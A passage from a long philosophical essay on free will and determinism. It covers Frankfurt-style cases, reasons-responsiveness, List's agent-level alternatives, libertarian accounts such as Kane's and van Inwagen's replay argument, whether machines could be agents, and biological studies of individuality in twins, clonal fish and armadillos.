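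Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and the two sides are not simply compatibilists and incompatibilists. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but contends that Frankfurt's argument is bad.

Even a successful Frankfurt case would not show that determined people are responsible. Black's device plays no part in the choice, whereas the causes in a deterministic world produce it. Frankfurt saw this problem and granted that incompatibilists could still use a revised principle, which excuses people who act *because* they could not have done otherwise. He preferred to excuse only those who act *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This would not excuse someone who does what he really wants. Compatibilists who follow him therefore need to say what kind of actual causes make a person responsible.

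### Acting for reasons

Frankfurt's own answer, from 1971, concerns desires about desires. Two addicts take a drug that neither can resist. One wishes his craving did not move him to act, and the other is glad that it does. Frankfurt holds that only the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. But people can also be at odds with their higher-order desires. The willing addict might be horrified to find himself so willing, and adding a third level of desire doesn't help, because he could be at odds with that desire too. Someone may also welcome her craving merely because she has given up resisting it.

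Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at how a person's choices depend on reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power to do something or refrain from it. Guidance control lies in how a person actually brings about what she does. Sally, a learner driver, steers to the right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have steered the car to the right himself. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car without regulative control over where it goes. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires only guidance control.

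Fischer and Ravizza test for guidance control by examining the mechanism that produces the action, which in Jones's case is his ordinary deliberation. They leave out Black's device, suppose that Jones has different reasons, and ask whether the same kind of deliberation would lead him to vote differently. They test the mechanism because Sally and Jones could not bring about a different outcome even if they had a reason to. The instructor would prevent the car from going anywhere else, and Black's device would prevent Jones from voting for the Democrat.

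They also have to decide how responsive the mechanism must be. If it had to produce the right action whenever there was a sufficient reason for it, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible. If responding to a single reason were enough, a deranged person with one odd exception to his behaviour would qualify. Their intermediate standard, which the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out, has three parts:

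- **Receptivity** is the capacity to recognise reasons. The mechanism must recognise them in a pattern that makes sense, and some of them must be moral reasons.
- **Reactivity** is the capacity to act on the reasons it recognises. This can be much weaker than receptivity.
- **Ownership** requires that the person has taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see that her conduct makes a difference in the world, accept that others may properly praise or blame her for it, and have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through trickery or brainwashing.

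The supplement illustrates the first two with Matilda, who is waltzing. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her responses would be irrational, and she would not be receptive in the required way. In another case, she hears that her mother has been seriously injured. She recognises that she ought to go and help, but keeps dancing because she is having too much fun. Fischer and Ravizza can still hold her responsible, because her deliberation responds to a sensible range of other reasons.

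A deterministic brain can meet this standard, because the test is whether the action would change if the reasons changed. It doesn't require two possible outcomes from the same state. Matilda might keep dancing in every exact replay of the evening, even though she would have stopped if offered $1,000.

Michael McKenna and Paul Russell find this ironic. We blame Matilda for ignoring her mother's injury, but if determinism is true, she would ignore it every time in exactly those circumstances. The evidence that she had control is that she would have responded to a different reason, money. Fischer and Ravizza answer that reacting to one sufficient reason shows a general capacity to react to any reason the mechanism recognises.

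That answer causes trouble with addiction. Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would refuse it only for an unusually strong reason. By Fischer and Ravizza's rule, one such refusal would show that he can react to every reason he recognises, including weak ones. To avoid this, they say that the strong reason gives him extra energy or focus, and that a different mechanism is then at work. Critics see no basis for this. One could just as well say that a single mechanism responds only to strong reasons. Ishtiyaque Haji proposes telling mechanisms apart by the desire that leads to the action, the motives behind that desire and the person's values. A rule of this kind seems necessary, because otherwise the verdict on Brown depends on how we choose to describe him.

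A different objection to the ownership requirement is that it seems to excuse a man who never regards himself as a proper target of blame, since he has not taken responsibility for how he acts. Yet his refusal may be part of what we blame him for. One can also imagine a manipulator who instils the required beliefs along with everything else. These difficulties are real, but they concern the details. The account still explains, without denying determinism, why a compulsion can excuse someone while ordinary selfishness does not.

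Daniel Dennett argues in *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984) that this sort of control is the kind people have reason to want. We want to decide what to do, and to decide wisely given what we expect and desire, without being controlled by someone else, and determinism prevents none of this. List makes a similar point about courts. A judge distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, but does not ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that shaped his character.

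Dennett's best-known example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when ordered to recant. Luther was claiming responsibility for his stand, and we admire him no less if his conscience really did leave him no choice. Philosophers who think responsibility requires alternatives reply that he had formed that conscience through earlier choices, when he did have alternatives. Susan Wolf argues instead that praise and blame have different requirements. Someone who acts well for good reasons deserves no less praise for being unable to act badly, but it would be unreasonable to blame a person who was unable to see or do what was right.

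Dennett is persuasive about the control people need to run their lives. A sceptic can agree that this control is worth having and still deny that it makes anyone deserve to suffer. Dennett's argument is therefore a stronger defence of agency than of basic desert.

### Alternatives at the level of agents

List thinks that freedom without alternative possibilities would be too weak, and he argues that people have alternatives even if physics is deterministic. Determinism implies that only one future sequence of events is *physically* possible. To conclude that only one action is possible *for the agent*, one has to assume that whatever is physically impossible is also impossible for the agent, and List rejects this assumption.

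His reason is that physics and psychology describe the world at different levels of detail. A microstate specifies everything physical. A macrostate, which List calls an agential state, specifies a person and her surroundings in the terms of psychology or decision theory, such as what she believes and wants. A person's macrostate cannot differ without some difference in the microstate (supervenience), but many microstates can give rise to the same macrostate (multiple realisability).

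A model with two microstates is enough to show the consequence. In macrostate A, a voter with certain beliefs and desires is considering a motion and has not decided. In B she has raised her hand, and in C she has kept it down.

| Microstate at the start | Macrostate at the start | What always follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | C |

The physics is deterministic, since microstate 1 always leads to B and microstate 2 always leads to C. But macrostate A, even when completely specified, can be followed by either B or C, so the world is indeterministic at the macro level of description.

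List states this generally. Let *h* be a possible physical history of the world, and *h*ₜ the part of it up to time *t*. Under determinism, if two possible histories *h* and *h′* match up to *t* (*h*ₜ = *h′*ₜ), they are the same history (*h* = *h′*). A function σ assigns to each microstate the macrostate it gives rise to, so here σ(1) = σ(2) = A. The physical histories that start in 1 and 2 differ from the beginning, which is consistent with determinism. Applying σ to each stage turns them into A followed by B and A followed by C, which start the same and then branch. An action is possible for the agent at *t* if it occurs in some macro-level history that matches hers up to *t*.

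On this view, a replay that restores every molecule will produce the same vote, but one that restores only the voter's psychology and visible surroundings may not. List can therefore accept physical determinism and still hold that the voter could have chosen otherwise. He applies the same reasoning to computers, where the logic gates may fix every step while a description of the system's goals leaves more than one action open.

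A natural objection is that this openness is only ignorance. Anyone who knew that the voter was in microstate 1 could be certain that she would raise her hand. Similarly, a face-down card is already a particular card, such as the queen of spades, even though the players don't know which of the fifty-two it is.

List answers that possibility is relative to a state, not to what anyone knows. Even an observer who knew the position of every molecule would have to agree that some microstates of A lead to B and others to C. He thinks the macrostate is the right state to use because our best explanations of human behaviour use it. Political scientists explain a vote by supposing that the voter had several options, compared them in light of her preferences, and chose one. List argues that if we cannot explain her behaviour well without supposing this, we have evidence that the options are real, just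 as the success of explanations that assume electromagnetism is evidence that it is real.

This shows that openness at the level of agents is more than ignorance. It is less clear that this openness gives the voter control. A tossed die, described in everyday terms, can also land on any of six faces. List would say that the die is not an agent, because talk of choice adds nothing to our explanation of how it lands. But to have control, the voter needs more than a macrostate with two possible outcomes.

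The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on compatibilism raises two objections along these lines. The voter has no power over the laws that connect microstates with macrostates, so the consequence argument may apply to List's alternatives too. And if macrostate A includes all her beliefs and desires, nothing in her psychology explains why B followed rather than C. Which microstate she was in seems to be a matter of luck. List can say that her intention to raise her hand made the difference to whether it went up, but this does not explain why she formed that intention. Libertarians face a similar problem with undetermined choices, and List faces it too because he restores open alternatives.

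Other critics argue that the physical and agential levels are connected. List says one could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of agents. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a simple probabilistic model meant to show this, based on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an imagined "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts can bear on what an agent is able to do. If so, we cannot always ignore the microstate when we ask what an agent's options are.

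List's model also shows only that agents *can* have alternatives in a physically deterministic world. Whether real people have them depends on psychology. If a full description of someone's beliefs, desires and circumstances always determined what she did next, her macro-level history would not branch either. Robert Sapolsky believes something close to this, and Kevin Mitchell thinks no evidence supports it. List accepts that scientific developments could force him to give up his view, but they would also undermine the ordinary practice of explaining people's actions by their reasons.

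### Whether ordinary people are compatibilists

Both sides in this debate appeal to common sense. Compatibilists point out that people thank a neighbour for collecting the mail and blame a con artist for fraud without waiting for physicists to settle whether determinism is true. Incompatibilists reply that people normally assume determinism is false, or ignore it, and would withdraw their praise and blame if they took it seriously.

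Philosophers began testing such claims experimentally around the turn of the century. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in 2006 and by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe in 2007 on whether ordinary people think free will is compatible with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on alternative possibilities describes the results as mixed when people explicitly assume that determinism is true. List cites a 2025 paper by Mark Carstensen and colleagues, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, as evidence that people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could go either way.

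People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Most participants in the study by Vonasch, Danielson and Mele said people have free will despite the influence of genes, neurons and culture. But influences can leave several actions open, so those participants may not have been compatibilists. To test for compatibilism, researchers have to make clear that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible outcome, and that the person's own reasoning is still among its causes. Someone who misses the second point may deny free will because they have mistaken determinism for fatalism.

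If most people do think of free choice as a fork in the road, Dennett's freedom without alternatives departs from the ordinary idea, even if it is all the freedom they need. List's view fits the ordinary idea better, but only if people picture the fork at the level of beliefs and desires. If they imagine that the whole physical world could have gone either way, List means something different from what they mean by "could have done otherwise".

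## The case that agency needs an undetermined choice

Libertarians hold that when someone chooses freely, the whole past and the laws of nature leave at least two choices open, and the person settles which one happens. List's alternatives at the level of beliefs and desires would not satisfy them, because the underlying physical state still allows only one outcome. Robert Kane, one of the view's most influential recent defenders, admits that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an undetermined choice before it occurs. He calls the power to do so "antecedent determining control" and denies that free will requires it.

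Most libertarians about free will argue that free will and responsibility require undetermined choices. The philosopher Helen Steward makes the stronger claim that agency itself requires them. In her view, to act is to settle something that was not settled before. If the state of the world in 1900 had already settled everything, nobody alive today would settle anything, and there would be no agents, human or animal. Steward requires more of an agent than the capacity to act for goals on the basis of representations, which a fully determined spider could have.

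The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* identifies two questions that divide these theories. One is what causes a free act: nothing, earlier events that do not guarantee it, or the agent herself. The other is where the indeterminism must occur in the process leading to the act.

### Chance before the choice

Two-stage models, which go back to the psychologist William James in 1884, place chance in the first stage of a decision, when options come to mind. Suppose a man's train is cancelled and he wonders how to get to work. Whether he thinks of cycling may be a matter of chance. Once he has some options, he compares them and picks the one he thinks best. This second stage can be completely deterministic.

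The two-stage model keeps chance from directly causing an act. The Information Philosopher's *Chance NOT the Direct Cause of Human Action* quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who said he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him "leap into the garden and eat a slug". In a two-stage model, the trigger could at most make him think of eating a slug, and he would reject the idea.

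Henry Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, describes a way for brains to adjust how much chance affects their search for ideas. He wrote the relevant chapter with Kevin Mitchell, the neuroscientist who criticised Sapolsky. When an animal's actions keep failing, cells in its brainstem release norepinephrine across the cortex. This disrupts the patterns that networks of neurons had settled into, so that noise can bring up options the animal had not considered.

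It is less clear what the chance adds to the man's freedom. He controls the second stage just as a compatibilist says he does. If he would have cycled only had the idea occurred to him by chance, his ability to do otherwise depended on something he did not control. He is in much the same position as Pereboom's Joe, who could have paid his tax only if a moral reason had happened to occur to him. A deterministic process that shuffled the options would serve the man just as well. Daniel Dennett sketched a two-stage model as the best that libertarians could hope for, but he remained a compatibilist.

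### Robert Kane's torn decisions

Kane puts the chance in the decision itself, though only in some decisions. He accepts the demand behind Strawson's regress, that people must be responsible for whatever in their character makes them act as they do. He tries to stop the regress with "self-forming actions", undetermined choices that people make when torn and that help shape who they become. Later acts, such as Luther's stand, may follow inevitably from the resulting character and still be free.

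In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to keep going. Kane supposes that she is making two efforts at once, one to reach each decision. Each effort interferes with the other, and the conflict creates chaos in her neural networks, which magnifies tiny undetermined events in individual neurons. Which effort will succeed is undetermined until one does. The indeterminism is an obstacle to each effort, and it comes from the conflict in her own will.

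Kane notes that people can be responsible for succeeding at something even when chance might have made them fail. Suppose an angry man slams his arm on a glass table, trying to break it, and chance events in his nerves affect the force of the blow, so that the table might survive. If it breaks, he can hardly say that chance broke it, since he did what he was trying to do. The businesswoman is trying to do both things, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds in one of her efforts and acts for her own reasons.

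The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we blame the man for the broken table on the grounds that he was already responsible for trying to break it. The businesswoman's efforts come from a conscience and an ambition she already had, so we can ask whether she was responsible for those. Kane would point to earlier self-forming actions, but a child's first such action has none before it, so he needs the undetermined choice itself to create some new responsibility. It is also strange to say that someone is trying to make two incompatible decisions at once. Kane can reply that brains do many things in parallel without our noticing. But even if she is making both efforts, nothing about them explains why one succeeded and not the other.

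### Rewinding a single choice

Van Inwagen, though he believes in free will, turned this worry into a thought experiment. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. After she chooses, God repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state shortly before the choice and lets it run again. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* reproduces the figures from van Inwagen's 2000 paper. Counting the original choice, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand.

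Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching the replays would become convinced that the next result will be a matter of chance. Nothing distinguishes the original choice from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too. Alice's character, reasons and efforts so far were the same at the start of every run, yet she sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. The luck objection is that it is hard to see what she contributed that made the difference.

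He expects the ratio to settle because of the law of large numbers. If every replay has the same probability *p* of ending in a lie, and the replays do not affect one another, the proportion of lies in *n* replays will almost certainly approach *p* as *n* grows. The typical distance from *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.5 and 1,001 replays, this is about 1.6 percentage points, and 508 lies is less than one point above half. Tosses of a fair coin would follow the same pattern, which is why the figures seem to count so strongly against Alice's agency.

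The steady ratio is not much evidence against free will, because no series of results would look like free will. Pruss (2022) lists three possibilities: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every replay comes out the same way, or the proportion never settles. If every replay came out the same way, Alice would look determined. If the proportion never settled, she would look no more in control than she does with a steady one. The replays make it easier to see a difficulty that was already there with a single undetermined choice.

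Libertarians commonly reply that Alice, unlike a coin, acts for her own reasons on every replay, whichever way she chooses. Alfred Mele suggests that she may also be partly responsible for the odds, because her earlier choices shaped them. If years of honesty have reduced the probability that she lies to 1%, she deserves some credit for that. Both replies show that Alice has more control than a coin does, but they leave open whether she controls *which* of her reasons she acts on this time, which is the control libertarians said determinism would take away.

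Potter and Mitchell question whether there is any fixed probability for the ratio to approach. Like the philosopher Lara Buchak, they argue that a finite series of replays always has some ratio, and that van Inwagen simply assumes a true probability lies behind it. They also extend Mitchell's argument against Sapolsky, arguing that no brain could store in advance the odds of every response to every situation.

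This second argument fails because a probability need not be stored anywhere. A die, for example, contains no record of its one-in-six chances. Physics may also supply the probabilities that Potter and Mitchell do without. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff points to the Born rule, which gives the exact probability of each possible result of a quantum measurement. He argues that if physics fixes how likely he is to water his dragon tree, it constrains him as much as determinism would. Potter and Mitchell can deny that the Born rule applies to decisions in this way, because they do not think individual quantum events settle decisions. But even if Alice had no fixed probability of lying, that would not give her control over whether she lied.

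The philosophers Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe try to answer the objection by looking at how long a decision takes. In their example, Jane is choosing between holidays in Hawaii and Colorado. She considers every feature of both trips, decides how much each matters to her, and books the trip that comes out ahead. McCall and Lowe grant that if God reran her deliberation, she might weigh things slightly differently and book the other trip. They call her situation "two-way rational" because either choice would be reasoned, unlike a coin toss.

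Neil Levy rejects this in *Bad luck once again*. Jane's reasons explain why she chose between Hawaii and Colorado and did not consider Afghanistan, but he argues that only chance explains why she chose Hawaii *rather than* Colorado. Potter and Mitchell side with McCall and Lowe. They say that by the time Jane books, she has given her reasons definite weights, which explain her choice. That is a good explanation of why she booked Hawaii at the end of her deliberation, but Levy can still ask why she ended up with those weights when the same Jane could have ended up with others. Potter and Mitchell concede that noise is part of the answer, but say that she needs only enough control to satisfy her interests, not control over every step.

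If brains are indeterministic, the luck objection is a problem for most compatibilists as well as libertarians. Most compatibilists want free will to survive the discovery that our world is indeterministic, so they too would have to explain why an undetermined choice is more than luck. McKenna (2025) argues that reasons-responsiveness alone cannot explain this.

### The agent as a cause

Derk Pereboom's version of the objection does not depend on probabilities fixed in advance. In his example, a woman has moral reasons to do something and equally strong selfish reasons not to. If only events such as her having these reasons can cause her decision, and those events leave it open, then nothing settles what she decides. Pereboom says the agent "disappears" at the crucial moment.

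Agent-causal theorists agree with him about theories like Kane's and conclude that something other than events must settle the decision. They say that the woman herself causes it, as a persisting being with the power to bring about one decision or the other. Her reasons incline her but do not determine how she uses that power. Roderick Chisholm compared a person acting freely to God, a prime mover whom nothing else moves. In Timothy O'Connor's more naturalistic version, the power emerges when physical parts are organised in the right way but does not reduce to what the parts do. Steward attributes such a power to many animals. She thinks an agent can be free without being able to make a mad choice. In her example, a man has every reason to move in with his girlfriend and none against it. Being able to suddenly decide not to would not make him freer, and it is enough that he could have held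 off deciding.

Van Inwagen thinks the rewinding argument works just as well against agent causation. In some replays Alice causes herself to lie and in others to tell the truth, and before each replay we still have no idea which she will do. Agent-causal theorists reply that he confuses being unpredictable with being out of control. An event happens by mere chance if nobody brings it about, they say, but Alice does bring this one about. Exercising that power is controlling what happens, so there is no further control for her to lack.

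This is a good answer if people have this power, but it is much less certain that they do. We normally explain why something happened when it did by citing a change, such as a spark or a sudden thought. Alice existed long before the lie, so her existence cannot explain its timing. Her reasons can, but then it is hard to say what she adds to them. Goff's point about the Born rule also applies here. If physics fixed the odds of Alice's brain producing a lie at 50%, then over many such choices she would have to lie about half the time, even though she used the power freely. Either something makes her choices match the odds, which looks like a constraint on her, or the match is an enormous coincidence. An agent-causal theorist can avoid this problem by predicting that brains depart from the odds that physics gives, but there is no evidence that they do.

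### Spontaneous behaviour in flies and snails

Biologists have asked what use unpredictable behaviour is to an animal. Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, begins with animals whose predictability gets them killed. When a fish senses a sudden pressure change on one side, it bends into a C shape and darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this response with a rear part of its body, so the fish darts into the snake's mouth. A cockroach runs away from a puff of air, but at an angle that varies so much that a predator cannot aim ahead of it.

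Brains also regulate this variability. Experimenters tethered a fruit fly so that it flew in place, and heated it with an infrared beam whenever it tried to turn left. The fly, which had turned left and right equally often, learned to stop turning left. The marine snail *Aplysia* normally varies its feeding movements, but training can make them regular. In both animals, behaviour starts out variable and becomes predictable with practice.

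Some of the variability comes from inside the animal. Flies turn their heads to follow a moving grating, and the variation in their motion-sensing neurons is too small to account for the variation in their head movements. The timing of flies' spontaneous turns has the mathematical signature of an unstable nonlinear system, which magnifies tiny disturbances, and does not look like simple random noise.

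Brembs thinks determinism is false, but his evidence about flies does not depend on that. He says nobody yet knows whether the tiny disturbances are quantum events or ordinary thermal noise, and that it does not matter. A deterministic chaotic system would magnify them just as well. The experiments show that small animals start actions without an external trigger and control how predictable they are, which is good evidence of agency in a modest sense, but they do not show that a fly in exactly the same state could have turned the other way.

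Brembs rejects free will as a "metaphysical entity" and wants to keep the term for a biological trait that comes in degrees. He places this trait between chance and necessity, and compares it to evolution, which combines random mutation with lawful selection. But a process that mixes chance and law is still indeterministic, so the luck objection also applies, at least if the trait is supposed to make anyone responsible. Brembs's trait is closer to what compatibilists call agency than to what Kane is looking for.

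### Mitchell and Potter on noisy brains

Mitchell and Potter defend libertarian free will. On their view, physical quantities never have infinitely precise values, so the present state of a brain limits its possible futures without determining which one happens. They call this "pervasive indefiniteness", and they reject the idea of a deterministic brain that quantum events occasionally disrupt. This interpretation of physics is disputed, but it lets them say that no particular random event causes a decision.

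If physics leaves several futures open, Mitchell argues, what the brain's activity means to the animal can help settle which one happens. Evolution and experience have set up the brain's circuits to respond to what a signal stands for, such as food or a threat, rather than to exactly which neurons fired. Because the circuits embody the reasons of the whole organism, he holds that their working through a problem is the organism deciding. People can also reflect on their reasons and change their minds while they deliberate.

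Potter and Mitchell give noise a different role in different decisions:

- In familiar situations we act from habit, and might do the same thing in a thousand replays out of a thousand. We are still in control, because our earlier choices formed the habit.
- When we do not care which option we take, or cannot find out which is better, we let noise break the tie.
- When we need new ideas, noise helps to supply them, as in the two-stage model.
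- When we are torn, like Jane, noise affects the whole deliberation, and we keep it within limits that suit our purposes.

They give up a power that many libertarians want. If Jane's deliberation has led her firmly towards Hawaii, she cannot book Colorado the next instant, and they think the power to do so would only be a power to act irrationally. She could still have done otherwise, because both options were open when she began to deliberate, and because until she committed herself she could have stopped, thought again and gradually changed her mind.

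*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply from October 2025, objects that on this account organisms gain control by restraining the indeterminism in their parts, so they could have just as much control in a deterministic world. Potter and Mitchell would answer that the openness at the lower level is what leaves room for the organism's reasons to make a difference. But they also point out that a computer's hardware and software constrain the flow of electrons, which they call "utterly commonplace", and this example counts against them. Engineers design computers so that the same program with the same input gives the same result, and the program still explains what the electrons do. If organisation can make a difference in a machine built to be repeatable, it does not need an open future to make a difference in a brain. Mitchell and Potter's account of how organisms act for reasons is persuasive,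 but it works equally well as a compatibilist account.

### What a machine would need

These theories give libertarians different reasons to resist the parity argument, and an engineer could easily remove some of those reasons. A program could propose several plans, evaluate them and carry out the best. If a physical random source, such as Turing's radium, influenced which plans it proposed, chance would enter exactly where two-stage models put it. A random number generator that runs on a fixed rule would not count, since its outputs are determined. If the program also met the other conditions for agency, a two-stage theorist would have no reason to treat it differently from a person. If it seems absurd that a speck of radium could make the difference between a mechanism and a free agent, it is hard to see why chance in the supply of ideas should make that difference for people.

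Kane would require more than a random source that breaks ties between two plans, since that would be a coin toss. The machine would need two conflicting aims of its own, and the conflict would have to make the outcome undetermined. His theory doesn't limit this to neurons, and someone could build hardware in which two goal-seeking processes physically disturb each other. Shabo challenges libertarians to say how an undetermined action differs from an openly randomised outcome, and this challenge would apply to the machine as it does to us. If the answer is that the competing efforts belong to the machine and express what it cares about, then its agency depends far more on having such efforts than on the randomness.

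For agent-causal theorists, randomness would at most leave room for a machine to act as a cause, and the machine would still need the power to do so. On O'Connor's view, that power depends on how a thing's parts are organised, so a machine might conceivably have it, but we do not know which kinds of organisation produce it. There is also no agreed experiment that would detect it in a machine or a human.

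Mitchell and Potter come closest to reserving agency for living things. An organism has to work constantly to keep itself from falling apart, and they trace its goals and reasons back to that need. A chess program is no worse off after losing a game. This difference between most machines and most animals has nothing to do with determinism, since an organism in a deterministic world would also have to work to stay alive. Potter also doesn't treat being alive as a strict requirement for agency. He hopes to turn his criteria for agency into measurements that researchers could apply to AI. One candidate measures whether a large-scale description of a system gives more information about what causes what than a description of all its smallest parts.

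Mitchell (2023), in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, argues that a system cannot learn what causes what by passively receiving data, and has to act on the world and see what changes. He was writing about models that mostly absorbed text and images, whereas many current AI systems run programs, check the results and try again. He suggests that artificial agents might be robots, or software that acts in a simulated environment. Yet Potter and Mitchell note that a computer simulation run twice from the same starting conditions will produce the same results. If software could become an agent in such a simulation, without any physical source of randomness, agency would not require an undetermined choice.

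## Do identical genes and surroundings produce identical individuals?

Biologists can raise many animals with the same genes in surroundings as alike as they can make them, though they can't rerun one animal's life like a computer simulation. These experiments test the loosest reading of the replay argument, in which "the same inputs" means the same genes and a similar upbringing.

### Identical twins

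Identical twins who grow up together are the closest human case to individuals with identical genes and surroundings. In 2015, Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of almost 18,000 traits. *Missing compared to what?* reports that they attributed 49% of the variation between people to genetic differences and 17% to surroundings that twins share, such as their home, which leaves about a third that neither explains.

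Researchers usually attribute this third to the "non-shared environment", meaning whatever happens to one twin and not the other. But they calculate it by subtraction, so it also includes measurement error, as Davey Smith (2011) points out in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*. In *Hair Cortisol in Twins*, identical twins' scores for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, had a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. When some participants answered again two years later, their new scores had a correlation of only 0.58 with their old ones. A participant's score predicted their twin's almost as well as it predicted their own two years later, so a good part of the apparent difference between twins may be error or change within a person. For general cognitive ability, *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities*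 gives an average correlation of 0.86 between identical twins, close to the figure for the same people taking the tests twice.

Error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since twins also differ in plain facts such as whether they get cancer. Davey Smith cites a Nordic study of 11 cancers in which the non-shared environment accounted for 58% to 82% of the variation. In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed looking for systematic causes of differences between siblings, such as parents treating them differently. A later review of such studies, mostly of behaviour in the first two decades of life, found that the causes researchers had measured typically explained about 3% of the variation. Plomin and Daniels had called the alternative, that chance events add up over a life, "a gloomy prospect", because it would give researchers little to study.

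The geneticist Sewall Wright had encountered a similar puzzle in guinea pigs. In an inbred strain with almost no genetic differences, he and Herman Chase attributed 89% of the variation in coat pattern to factors that littermates did not share. They graded the coats independently and found that grading error accounted for little of the variation.

### Clonal fish raised apart

The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater fish whose offspring are clones. The young need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, used newborns whose mothers were all sisters from a single brood. They put each newborn in one quarter of a tank, behind sponge that let water through but hid the other fish. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers placed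 each one in a bare round tank four times, two days apart, and recorded how far it swam in five minutes.

Four trials per fish make it possible to separate lasting differences from passing ones. Let *B* be the variance between the fishes' own averages, and *W* the variance of each fish's results around its own average. Repeatability is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

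*R* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

A fish that swims far one day because something startled it adds to *W*, while a fish that swims far every time adds to *B*. If the clones were interchangeable, *R* would be zero, no matter how erratically each one swam.

Bierbach and colleagues found a repeatability of about 0.3. Most of the variation came from the same fish swimming different distances on different days, but individuals also showed lasting differences that neither genes nor planned differences in rearing could explain. Some of the clones had lived in groups for their first 7 or 28 days, which made no detectable difference to how much individuals varied. The clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies had in similar tests, although Atlantic mollies, one of their parent species, are not clones.

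Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, looked for when such differences begin. They put 26 newborn clones in separate tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, over 70 days. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.3, because a fish is more likely to resemble itself an hour later in its home tank than two days later in a strange one. Fish that were faster in the first week still tended to be faster in the tenth, and the gaps between individuals widened as the fish grew. Neither body size nor which of eight mothers a fish came from explained the differences.

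The differences began early, which suggests that something before birth caused them. Laskowski and colleagues mention hormones or nutrients from the mother, chemical marks that affect gene activity, and random variation in embryo growth. They also acknowledge that the fish could have had different experiences in the hours between birth and the move to their tanks. In the earlier study, small differences in temperature, smell or the position of food could have had lasting effects. For instance, a fish that found food by exploring might have gone on to explore more.

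### Accidents in the embryo

Klaus Gärtner spent two decades trying to find out why laboratory animals vary. He used inbred strains and standardised the animals' care, but neither step did much to reduce the variation. Moving animals into the wild did not increase it, according to *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28*. He estimated that surroundings after birth accounted for only 20% to 30% of the range in inbred mice's body weights, and called the source of the rest the "third component".

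Gärtner also made identical twins by splitting eight-cell embryos in two and placing each half in a different surrogate mother. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, write that these experiments produced the 70% to 80% figure for the share of variance in body weight that neither genes nor shared environment explained. The two accounts give the same figure but apply it to different animals. Davey Smith adds that the embryo transfers ruled out the environment before birth as a major source of variation.

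Nine-banded armadillos provide a natural version of this experiment. A fertilised armadillo egg always splits into four embryos, which share one placenta. In *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, Ballouz, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) took blood from five sets of quadruplets three times over 18 months. They first examined a process in which each cell of a female mammal, early in her life, switches off one of its two X chromosomes, apparently at random. All the cells that descend from it keep the same one switched off. This process produces the patches of colour on a calico cat.

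Ballouz and colleagues estimated from the differences between armadillo sisters that the switch happens when there are only about 25 relevant cells. With so few cells, the split is often uneven. If each cell is equally likely to keep either chromosome, the formula for the spread in van Inwagen's replays gives a typical departure of 10 percentage points from an even split. A sister could easily end up with one X chromosome active in 60% of her cells and the other in 40%, and she would keep roughly that ratio for life. Using genes on the X chromosome, the researchers could match an average of 2.56 of the four sisters to their earlier blood samples, compared with about one by guessing. They found similar but weaker signals on the other chromosomes.

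These differences are small. Siblings' overall patterns of gene activity had a correlation of about 0.99, and the study examined blood, not brains or behaviour. But it does show how an event in a few embryonic cells can permanently affect an adult. *Stochasticity in genetics and gene regulation* (van Heyningen, 2024) lists other processes with a random element, including how mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are distributed when cells divide. Leao and colleagues propose using armadillos to study such chance events in mammalian brains, where their effects are still mostly speculative.

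### From wiring to behaviour in flies

Insects provide much better evidence about brains. In the 1970s Corey Goodman and others examined nerve cells behind the small extra eyes of cloned grasshoppers. Genes strongly influenced the number of large cells and whether they connected to their targets, but not how many connections they made. The position of the cells varied by several hundred micrometres.

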